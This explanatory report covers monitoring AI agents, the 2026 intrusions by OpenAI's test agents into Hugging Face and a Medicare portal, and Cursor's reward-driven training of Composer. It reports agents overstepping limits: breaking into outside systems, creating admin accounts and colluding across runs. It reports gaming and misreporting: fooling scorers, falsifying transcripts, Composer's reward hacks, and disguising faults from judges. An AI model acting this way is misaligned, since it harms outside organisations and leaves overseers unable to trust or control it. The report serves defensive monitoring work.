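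Advani created the test's anomalies by having GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good trajectories. In one example, an agent that was changing a customer's phone contract also searched for new apps to download. The test contained 836 altered trajectories and 1,000 good ones. The table compares the network with two model judges and with Isolation Forest, a standard method for finding outliers. The false-positive rates are approximate, calculated from other figures in the paper because it does not report them.

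| Detector | Sensitivity | Precision | False-positive rate | Time per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 91% | 94% | 5% | 32 ms |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 as judge | 98% | 93% | 6% | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o Mini as judge | 97% | 89% | 10% | 735 ms |
| Isolation Forest | 70% | 43% | 78% | under 1 ms |

Isolation Forest's precision was below the 46% that flagging every trajectory would have given. Advani averaged the steps in each trajectory, and one strange step barely changes that average, as with the second refund in a session of 40 calls. A company that uses a standard outlier detector to choose which sessions a judge sees could therefore discard most of the sessions it is looking for, depending on how it summarises them.

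Trajectory Guard is about 17 times faster than the fastest judge in the test. Its F1 score on the altered and good trajectories was 0.92, close to the 0.95 of Gemini Flash 1.5, the most accurate judge. It also found 86% of 3,802 anomalous trajectories from a security benchmark, and 92% of the 184 failures that Zhang and colleagues had collected. Those collections contain no harmless sessions, so these results don't measure its false alarm rate. Its F1 score fell from 0.96 on trajectories of two to five steps to 0.87 on those with more than ten, and most enterprise agents' trajectories will be at the longer end of that range.

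These error rates are probably lower than the detector would have in real use. The inserted steps are deliberately out of place, whereas a competent attacker tries to use steps that fit. Advani also chose the alert threshold on a validation set in which half of the trajectories were anomalous. A company with very few bad sessions would need a much stricter threshold to keep false alarms manageable. The detector would then catch fewer of the bad sessions, though the paper doesn't report how many fewer.

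### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that 10 out of a million sessions are harmful. A detector that uses little compute flags 99% of the harmful sessions and 1% of the harmless ones. A model judge then reviews the flagged sessions and classifies 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones as harmful.

| Stage | Sessions remaining | Harmful sessions among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
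| Before any check | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.001% |
| After the cheap detector | 10,010 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| After the model judge | 109 | 9.4 | 8.6% |

Without the judge, people would have to read about 10,000 alerts to find ten harmful sessions. At ten minutes each, this would take almost 1,700 hours. With the judge, it takes 18 hours, and about one alert in 12 is real. The detector alone would need a false-positive rate of about 0.001% for even half of its alerts to be real. Trajectory Guard's rate of 5% would produce about 50,000 false alerts for nine real ones.

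The figure of 109 assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the detector's. However, both use the same trace, so they will often misclassify the same harmless sessions. If the judge wrongly confirms 20% of the false alerts instead of 1%, about 2,000 alerts remain and the precision is 0.5%. A company should therefore measure the judge's false-positive rate on sessions that the detector has flagged, because the rate on ordinary sessions would be much lower.

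The result also depends on which model judges. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared how 16 models rated the severity of 2,904 coding sessions from 1 to 10. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, had inserted faults such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions into sessions from its own staff and from SWE-chat. Some models were consistently harsher than others. An alert threshold of 7 will therefore produce more alerts with a harsher model for the same agent behaviour.

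Real products can raise far more alerts than the 1% in this example. Techzine reports that Codenotary, which sells a monitoring product for agents, monitors more than three million agent interactions a day and that about 7% of them trigger an alert. That is about 210,000 alerts a day across its customers. Reading them at ten minutes each would take more than 4,000 people working full-time.

This figure comes from the vendor, Codenotary, and counts detections, including excessive token use and abnormal retries, rather than harmful events. Codenotary doesn't report how many of the detections people confirmed. It says that most came from unexpected behaviour in legitimate work, not from malware or outside attacks. The rate also depends on whether it is measured per interaction or per session. If a session has ten interactions and each has an independent 7% chance of an alert, 52% of sessions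 will contain at least one.

A company can improve precision with the same detector by running it only on sessions where harm is more likely. Suppose nine of the ten harmful sessions are among the 20,000 that involve a large or repeated refund. At the same error rates, the detector and judge would leave about ten alerts from that group, and eight or nine of them would be real. The shop would miss the tenth harmful session unless a fixed rule or random check caught it.

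## Tracing the 2026 intrusions by OpenAI's agents

When an alert turns out to be real, a company still has to find out who or what caused it. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in its own tests caused two intrusions. Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets, noticed one within days but couldn't tell whose agents were responsible. Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, did not notice the other until OpenAI wrote to it 12 weeks later.

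| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | July 11–13 | June 18 |
| First to notice | Hugging Face, in the week of July 13 | OpenAI, by August 12 |
| OpenAI tells the victim | July 20 | September 10 |
| The public learns of OpenAI's role | July 21 | September 24 |

### How two companies found they had the same incident

On July 16, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had reached some internal datasets and several service credentials. The company uses language models to sort its security records, and a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. The intruder's successful path was hidden among thousands of weak signals in several systems, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. Hugging Face ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded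 events and had a timeline within hours. It concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but didn't know which model the system used.

OpenAI had the missing evidence, and it had received alerts before the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on August 26, describes an alert on June 27 about suspicious network activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run. After a second alert on July 5, responders found an unauthorised administrator account in an internal service. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but the evaluations resumed on July 7. Leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that agents in separate runs were exchanging messages.

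Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The June decision was an easy mistake to make, because suspicious activity looks normal in a hacking test, where the agent is supposed to behave like an attacker.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its own data. On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual calls to the identity management systems in OpenAI's research environment. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. When the investigators asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental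 attack* that this is how OpenAI discovered it was responsible.

Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. An unfamiliar server name is easy to overlook among 17,000 events, but it becomes strong evidence once someone at OpenAI recognises it. The delay occurred mostly because nobody had compared the two sets of records.

OpenAI's public notice of July 21, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The August report specifies that the July 19 alert concerned actions against OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had not contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face therefore noticed the attack first, and OpenAI found its own part while investigating something else.

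### What the agents' transcripts added

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to the company's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The company recovered the actions from the agents' logs on an outside sandbox and matched them with its own platform logs. Even this detailed record couldn't show how many agents had taken part or why.

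Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used OpenAI's records to trace the intrusions. They worked inside OpenAI for six days on behalf of METR and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated and about 700 joined the attack.

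In July OpenAI said that the agents were after the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Locking away the solutions to prevent further intrusions would not remove that motive.

A small share of the activity was missing from the evidence, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. There was also too much material for the investigators to read themselves, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

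OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at July 7–13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues say their formal scope began on June 26, but virtually all the transcripts they read date from July 7 or later. They did not check OpenAI's report, so the account of the missed warnings depends largely on OpenAI's own statements.

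OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI made that judgement after it already understood the incident. An alert wouldn't have been enough on its own, since staff received one on June 27 and let the run continue.

### Twelve weeks without a trace in Australia

On June 18 (early on June 19 in Australia), an agent that OpenAI had asked to find out about medical spending gained access to non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which the minister released on November 23, to reconstruct what happened next.

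The agent used no private account or password, so Services Australia had no login to trace. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. OpenAI found the intrusion only because it searched old runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had documented the case by August 12.

OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and began validating the report the following Monday. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 24, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026).

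Roughly eight of the 12 weeks passed before OpenAI knew about the breach, a delay that better monitoring could have shortened. OpenAI then took the remaining four weeks to tell the agency. At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* also reports him saying that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts.

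OpenAI now says it will notify affected parties even when it has only partial information. It is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. In a later case in New South Wales, real-time monitoring allowed it to alert the state government within 48 hours.

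Searching old records takes a lot of work, partly because a list of visited addresses doesn't show what the agent did at each one. The Medicare portal is a public website, so a harmless visit and an intrusion can look the same in that list. A person or a model has to read the agent's actions to tell them apart. A company can reduce the work of a later search by recording the effect of each action when it happens.

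### Valid logins that hide an agent

Attribution is difficult even in less dramatic cases, because an agent often uses the credentials of a person or a service, so the affected system records a valid login. At Hugging Face, the agents used some real users' credentials that were already exposed on the internet. Inside OpenAI, many test runs shared one credential for a software service, so the agents could not be told apart by that credential in the service's logs.

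SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends watching machine identities, the accounts and credentials that programs use, for behaviour like that of a very fast and tireless person. This would help detect a sudden burst of activity, but not a single wrong payment made at normal speed.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies published in August, gives an example of such a payment. An agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a contract. The payment system's log would contain a permitted transaction but not the text that led the agent to make it.

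The guide therefore recommends combining three kinds of records. An access gateway is a checkpoint that receives an agent's requests to other systems, and an endpoint is the computer or server the agent runs on.

| Source | What it contributes | In the double refund |
|---|---|---|
| Access gateway | The attempted action and the authority behind it | Two requests to pay $150 with the refund agent's credential |
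| Endpoint | The state of the agent and its machine at that moment | Whether the usual program was running or someone had altered it |
| Harness | The purpose of the action and the credential used | The customer's request, the timeout and the second tool call |

OpenAI advises companies to record at least who started the task, which agent carried it out, which tool it used and the destination it acted on. The record should also include any approvals and blocked actions, the result, the actual effect and the relevant context, with sensitive text reduced or removed. It should link to the company's other security logs. The shop's default trace doesn't record the customer, any approval or the $300 that left the account.

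The list is sensible, though OpenAI offers no evidence that it is sufficient. It would help the company running the agent more than the victim, because an agent that breaks into another company's system has no reason to send its task number. The guide also warns against shared credentials, which OpenAI's own test environment used until July.

### Separating a timeout from fraud

The shop can use the minimum record to test the competing explanations for its double refund. It first has to match each payment in the ledger with a tool call in the harness.

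| What the joined records contain | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Two tool calls, and only a timeout before the second | The agent retried carelessly |
| The same, but one customer has several double refunds | The customer is exploiting the timeouts |
| Two tool calls, and an order note telling the agent to pay twice | Prompt injection |
| Two payments with the agent's credential, but only one tool call | Someone else used the credential |

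The shop could not detect the last case from the agent's trace alone, which would contain one normal refund. It would also miss the case in the payment log if it checked only whether the credentials were valid. Someone would have to compare the trace with the log to find it, just as the Hugging Face investigation advanced when two companies compared their lists of credentials.

The agent might have retried the payment even without the suspicious order note, so the note's presence doesn't prove that it caused the second payment. To test this, the shop can replay the session 50 times with a dummy payment tool, keeping the note in half of the runs and removing it from the rest. If the agent pays twice in 20 of the 25 runs with the note and in one of the 25 without it, the note is very probably the cause.

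Redaction can destroy this evidence. If the shop removes the order note from its records because the note contains a customer's words, a prompt injection will look like a careless retry. Keeping the full text in a separate store, as OpenTelemetry recommends, avoids this loss.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

After identifying the agent, a company has to stop it and revoke its access, and OpenAI's guide stresses that these are separate operations. Ending a task may leave a valid credential with another service, and revoking the credential doesn't stop work already under way.

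Ending OpenAI's evaluation runs didn't remove an administrator account that an agent had created. The alert of July 19 came at 12:03 UTC. The agent created the account at 16:48, and responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. They deleted the account at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours later. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone used the account in those hours. On the same day, agents in a separate run regained administrator access with key material that earlier runs had left behind.

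Stopping every copy also took time. By July 23, OpenAI had reports that all workloads using that family of models had been shut down, but it then found another version and stopped it on July 29. A company needs a complete inventory of its agents to be able to stop them all.

When an incident involves more than one company, each may control only part of the response. Hugging Face could revoke its credentials but could not stop agents running on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could stop the agents but had to ask Hugging Face to replace the credentials.

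The refund shop faces a smaller version of this problem. If an employee had stopped its agent 25 seconds into the first refund call, the payment service would still have paid the customer six seconds later. Revoking the credential might not have stopped the payment either, if the service checks credentials only when a request arrives. The shop would need a way to cancel or recover the payment.

OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that cover only the task at hand. A short lifetime alone is weak protection, because an agent that needs 1.1 seconds per refund could issue about 270 in five minutes. Limiting the credential to the task is more useful. If the credential allows refunds of up to $150 on one order, the payment service will refuse the second refund, provided that it counts the first as soon as it accepts the request.

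### How far laboratory incidents apply elsewhere

Ordinary companies don't run agents under the conditions that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, and most of the activity came from an unusually persistent research prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, its production instructions and harness reduced attempts to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. But it doesn't give the starting rate, so a company can't calculate how many attempts would remain in its own traffic.

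GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part, though with reduced safeguards. The Medicare case is closer to everyday use because the agent had a research task and wasn't told to hack anything. But that agent was also being tested without the usual safeguards, so neither incident shows how often a customer's agent would behave this way. The number of notified organisations, 100, can't be used to estimate a rate either, because OpenAI hasn't finished its review, which covers the company's own runs.

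One of the causes, impossible tasks, does occur in ordinary companies, for example when a file is missing or a refund tool is down all afternoon. In the hacking test, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore almost 50 times as likely to be discussed as any other. An agent should have an approved way to report that it can't finish, and the company should review any session in which an agent repeatedly tries to get around a block.

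Most companies are also more likely to suffer such an incident than to cause one on this scale. Hugging Face found that commercial models refused to analyse its attack logs because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It used an open model on its own computers instead, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Other companies can test such a model before they need it, and make sure that a credible report to their public security address reaches someone on call the same day, including weekends.

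## Cursor's training of a coding model on user sessions

A company can also use its agents' records to train the model itself, which means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Most developers train on fixed datasets and release a new model every few months. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has used reinforcement learning (RL) to train Composer, its own model for that agent, on users' reactions, and has released new weights several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes this system.

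Cursor still does most of Composer's training in simulation. The company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model attempts each coding task several times in a copy of the Cursor environment, and how training makes the better attempts more likely. Copying a computer is fairly easy, but simulating the person who directs and corrects the agent is harder. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models also sometimes detect a fake environment and behave differently there, trying tricks that might raise the reward. Training on real sessions avoids both problems.

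### One cycle every five hours

Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer. Most tasks are short, so a response usually comes within an hour. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, converts the responses into rewards, and updates all the model's weights. It then runs the updated version, called a checkpoint, through several sets of tests, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. If the tests reveal no significant regression, Cursor releases the checkpoint to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model. Their responses become the data for the next cycle.

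The cycle takes about five hours, so a great deal depends on the tests. A company that released every five hours would make 144 releases in 30 days. If each had a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one in the month would be 76%. The company could replace a bad checkpoint the same day only if somebody noticed the fault.

Frequent releases also make the model harder to monitor. AWS recommends two to four weeks of data for a baseline, and a company on this schedule could release 67 to 134 checkpoints in that time. Its spans should therefore record which checkpoint produced each response. Otherwise, an investigator can't tell whether a sudden change in behaviour came from a new release.

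Tests that a company builds from its own work can leak into the training data. This happened with Grok 4.5, a model that Cursor and SpaceXAI trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data and released in July 2026. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's code, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark. A company that trains on its sessions should set the test sessions aside first.

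### How a reward changes the weights

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, which gives each possible action $a$ in a situation $s$ a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. After an action earns a reward $R$, the training algorithm changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta \propto (R-\bar{R})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the log-probability of the action fastest. An action that earned more than the average becomes more likely, in proportion to the difference, and an action that earned less becomes less likely.

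Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives the rule without the average. Subtracting the average doesn't change the expected update, because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0.$$

But it reduces the noise. If every session earned four or five stars, the rule without the average would reinforce every action, and the difference between good and bad actions would become clear only after many sessions.

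In simulation, Cursor compares each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same task. A live user normally gets one answer to each request, so a company has to compare answers to different requests. A poor answer to an easy request can get a higher reward than a good answer to a hard one. This is probably one reason Jackson and colleagues find their live reward noisy and need large batches of sessions to make progress.

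The choice of rewards determines what the model will do when it is unsure. Jain's example concerns Cursor Tab, a small model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Suppose that Tab should show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Cursor can assign a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one, and 0 when Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

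$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

which is positive only when $p$ exceeds 25%. Cursor's actual reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of any further suggestions that follow.

### Why the data should come from the current version

The update rule is valid only if the actions come from the policy being updated. Suppose an old version of the refund agent repeated the payment after 20% of timeouts, and the current version does so after 1%. The current version rarely makes this mistake, but training on the old sessions would keep discouraging retries in general, possibly including harmless ones, such as repeating an order lookup.

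An algorithm can partly correct for this by weighting each old action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. But an action that has become 20 times as likely would then get 20 times the weight, so a few old sessions could dominate the update.

Cursor largely avoids the problem by releasing each version and training on users' responses to it. In September 2025, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data would also be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. A company's archive of last year's sessions is therefore of little use for this method, although other kinds of training can use it.

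A short training cycle also excludes outcomes that take longer to appear. The refund shop waits a week to see whether a customer contacts it again, and Cursor could release more than 30 checkpoints in that time. As agents take on tasks that last for hours, Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

### What the live comparisons found

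Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. The table also includes Jain's comparison of the new Tab model with its predecessor.

| Model | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 1.5 | Agent's edits that remain in the code | +2.28% |
| Composer 1.5 | Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Composer 1.5 | Response time | −10.3% |
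| Tab | Suggestions shown | −21% |
| Tab | Share of suggestions that users accept | +28% |

Cursor published these results without sample sizes or margins of error. Changes as small as the first two are hard to detect. If 10% of sessions led to a dissatisfied follow-up and the new version reduced that share to 9.7%, a company would need about 142,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Cursor probably has that much traffic, but the refund shop, with 10,000 sessions a month, would need more than two years to collect enough sessions.

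Tab now makes fewer unwanted suggestions. It makes 21% fewer suggestions overall, and the acceptance rate is 28% higher, so users accept about as many as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). If they used to accept 30 out of 100, they now accept about 30 out of 79, and the number they reject falls from 70 to about 49.

The share of edits that remain can rise because the agent avoids risky edits, even if some of them would have been useful. For example, if the agent makes 80 edits in response to 100 requests and 60 of them last, the share is 75%. If it then stops making ten risky edits, half of which would have lasted, 55 of 70 edits last. The share rises to 79%, but users get five fewer useful edits. The agent would probably also respond faster. Cursor doesn't report how often the two versions of Composer 1.5 made edits, so outsiders can't rule this out.

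Composer seems to get most of its ability from its earlier training, and the live training looks more like a finishing step. Kimi K2.5, the open model on which Cursor built Composer 2, scores 36.0 on CursorBench. Composer 2 scores 61.3 after further training on code and reinforcement learning in simulation.

It is unclear whether Cursor's live training continues. The announcements of Composer 2.5 in May 2026 and Grok 4.5 in July don't mention it. SpaceX bought Cursor in August and renamed it Grok Build on November 30, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

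### How Composer gamed its reward

A model games its reward when it learns to increase that reward without doing what its developers wanted. Live training gives a model many chances to do this, because it can exploit any flaw in how the company collects sessions or converts them into rewards. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

In one of them, Cursor discarded sessions that contained an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. A broken call received no reward, but the update rule could still make it more likely. Normal attempts at a hard task mostly failed, so training made them less likely. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the alternatives became more likely, including the broken call. On easy tasks, normal attempts succeeded, so training made them more likely and broken calls less likely. Cursor fixed the problem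 by keeping the broken calls and treating them as negative examples. It doesn't explain how it discovered the problem.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question and editing nothing. The share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilised.

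This case is harder to correct because some questions are useful. Tab's reward of 0 for making no suggestion is reasonable, since silence takes none of the programmer's time, but answering a question does take time. If an agent with Tab's rewards received −0.1 for each question, it would edit whenever the chance of acceptance exceeded 15% and ask only below that. Cursor hasn't published the correction it used.

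Similar problems occur in simulation. During its training, Composer 2 began to write long passages of reasoning into code comments, and at times used none of its tools except the terminal. Cursor sometimes adds rewards to correct such habits. Composer 2.5 found more elaborate shortcuts in tasks where it had to rebuild a feature that an agent had deleted from a program, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In one case it recovered the deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled a program to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor diagnosed both cases with agent-based monitoring tools, but doesn't describe a correction.

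Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes gaming the reward riskier but also harder to get away with, because real users object when they don't get what they need, and so each attempt works as a bug report. The argument is convincing for faults that users notice and dislike. But a programmer may never notice a security hole in code that works, and a customer has no reason to complain about being overpaid.

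### A reward for paying twice

Suppose the refund shop trains its agent on star ratings. After a timeout, the agent can pay again, which earns five stars, or check the first payment, which takes longer and earns four. It pays again after 2.5% of timeouts, so the average reward is 4.025. The reward for paying again is 0.975 above the average, and the reward for checking is 0.025 below it.

In a simplified version of the rule, each training cycle adds 0.1 times these differences to the two log-probabilities and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The odds of a second payment grow by about 10.5% per cycle. After 37 cycles, which take less than eight days at five hours each, the agent pays twice after half of all timeouts. Real training would start more slowly, because the second payment would appear in very few sessions at first.

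The shop could give zero reward to every session in which the ledger shows refunds totalling more than the price of the order. This would discourage the agent from paying a refund twice, but it might learn to pass every timeout to staff, much as Composer learned to ask questions. The reward would therefore also need a penalty for unnecessary transfers.

These rewards would still apply to the whole session, including the steps that were fine. Cursor used a more precise method when it trained Composer 2.5 in simulation. It inserted a short hint at the message where the model went wrong. For example, if the model had called a tool that doesn't exist, the hint could list the available tools. Cursor then adjusted the weights, for that message only, to make the model's output without the hint more like its output with the hint.

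For the double refund, the hint at step 8 could be that a timeout doesn't show whether a payment failed. Training would change that decision and leave the earlier steps mostly unchanged. But the shop would have to find the right message before training, and even the strongest judges tested on failed runs named the decisive step first only about half the time.

### The danger of rewarding a clean verdict

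A company with a model judge could use the judge's verdicts as the training reward. The judge can assess every session, while few users leave a rating. But training would then favour anything that earns a good verdict, whether or not the agent does better work.

Suppose the judge catches 90% of plain faults but only 10% of faults that the agent presents as reasonable. If a session gets a reward of 1 when it is not flagged and 0 when it is, a plain fault averages 0.1 and a disguised one averages 0.9. Correct work averages slightly more, perhaps 0.99, but training can reinforce only behaviour that the model already tries, and a model is more likely to produce a reassuring sentence by chance than a reliable way to handle timeouts. The refund agent might learn to write "the first payment failed" before it pays again, which would make the second payment look justified.

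If 200 sessions a month contain faults, the judge flags 180 of them at first and only 20 once the agent has learned to disguise every fault. A manager would see 89% fewer true alerts and conclude that the agent had improved. The shop could also no longer rely on the judge to reveal the problem.

OpenAI's models learned to hide their intent in much the same way, and OpenAI's guidelines now keep the models' reasoning away from automated graders. OpenAI presented evidence that earlier accidental exposure of the reasoning to graders had not made its models harder to monitor, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the company's analysis. Some accidental exposure may therefore do little harm. Even when the grader can't see the reasoning, a model can still learn to please it with its messages and actions.

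It is safer to use a monitor to find a kind of fault and then have people correct the reward or the tool, as Cursor did when Composer stopped making edits. But a company that keeps adjusting the reward until its monitor stops raising alerts will still be left with the faults that the monitor can't detect.

The shop should therefore keep at least one judge, and a random sample of sessions for human readers, out of training. If the share of sessions that the training judge flags falls from 8% to 2% while human readers still find 4% of sessions bad, the model has learned to satisfy the judge.

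### Which companies can train this way

A company needs access to a model's weights to apply the update rule. Cursor has this access because Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K2.5. A company that uses a commercial model through an API can't calculate the update or change the weights, so it depends on whatever training service the provider offers. Either kind of company also needs permission to train on its customers' sessions.

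Few companies have enough traffic to train a model this way. The refund agent reads and writes about 10,000 tokens in a session like the double refund, so the shop's sessions amount to roughly 100 million tokens a month. Cursor uses several billion tokens in each cycle, and the shop would need ten months to collect one billion. In five hours, the shop handles about 70 sessions, and only five or six of them include a refund call that timed out.

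The training also takes a lot of computing power. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor has tens of thousands of GPUs, the processors used for training, and it relies on another company, Fireworks AI, to run the model during reinforcement learning. Cursor's Lee Robinson estimated that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). By that estimate, Cursor's own training used about three times as much as the base. The estimate covers all of Composer 2's training, and a company with a small model like Tab would need much less.

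Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks argues in the same interview that companies with AI applications should generally move towards training their own models. Fireworks sells the infrastructure for such training, so it would gain if they did. He may be right about companies with a popular product and quick, reliable outcomes, but a company with the shop's traffic would mostly be training on noise.

Smaller companies can use their records to train a filter outside the model. Jain cites a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot scored each situation with a simple statistical model. The model had 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed no suggestion. Jain's team guesses that the score predicted whether the user would accept one.

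The shop could train a similar filter to predict which refunds it will later have to recover, and hold those for an employee. With 20 bad sessions a month, it would need many months to collect enough examples. The rule that holds any second refund on the same order works from the first day.

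## How Airbnb and NVIDIA improved assistants from their own records

A company with the refund shop's traffic can't copy Cursor's live training, but it can use its records to fix the parts of an agent that fail. Airbnb and NVIDIA both described such projects in October 2025. Both used supervised training, which pairs each example with a preferred answer and makes the model more likely to give that answer. This requires no live reward, so people can check the examples before a model learns from them.

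### Airbnb's labels from support staff

Airbnb has a system that drafts replies for its customer support staff. It retrieves company documents, ranks them and writes two possible replies, and a member of staff decides what to send. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, explain how the company turned these decisions into training data. (The agent in the title is the human.)

In the pilot, 40 staff labelled more than 5,000 cases from US customers. They recorded which draft was better, whether they used it and why, which retrieved documents were relevant, and what information was missing. At about 11 cases per person per day, they would label 5,000 cases in less than 12 working days. In a separate timing experiment, the four labels took about ten minutes per case, excluding outliers, so the pilot probably took more than 800 hours. Airbnb reports that these staff stayed about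 as productive as colleagues who did no labelling, which is surprising if labelling took almost two hours of each day.

Airbnb used the labels to train three open models, for retrieval, ranking and writing. It compared them with the versions it had already trained for these tasks, and with models trained on labels from its older process, in which people labelled past records offline. With the new process, an update takes weeks instead of three months.

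| Measure | Before | Older labels | Live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents among the first 75 retrieved | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Share of the top eight documents that are relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness score (0 to 1) | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the documents that people cited (0 to 1) | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies (0 to 1) | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

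Human raters preferred the new replies in 60% of comparisons and the old ones in 33%, and staff adopted the drafts 4.5% more often. But the older labels account for 40% to 70% of each improvement in the table.

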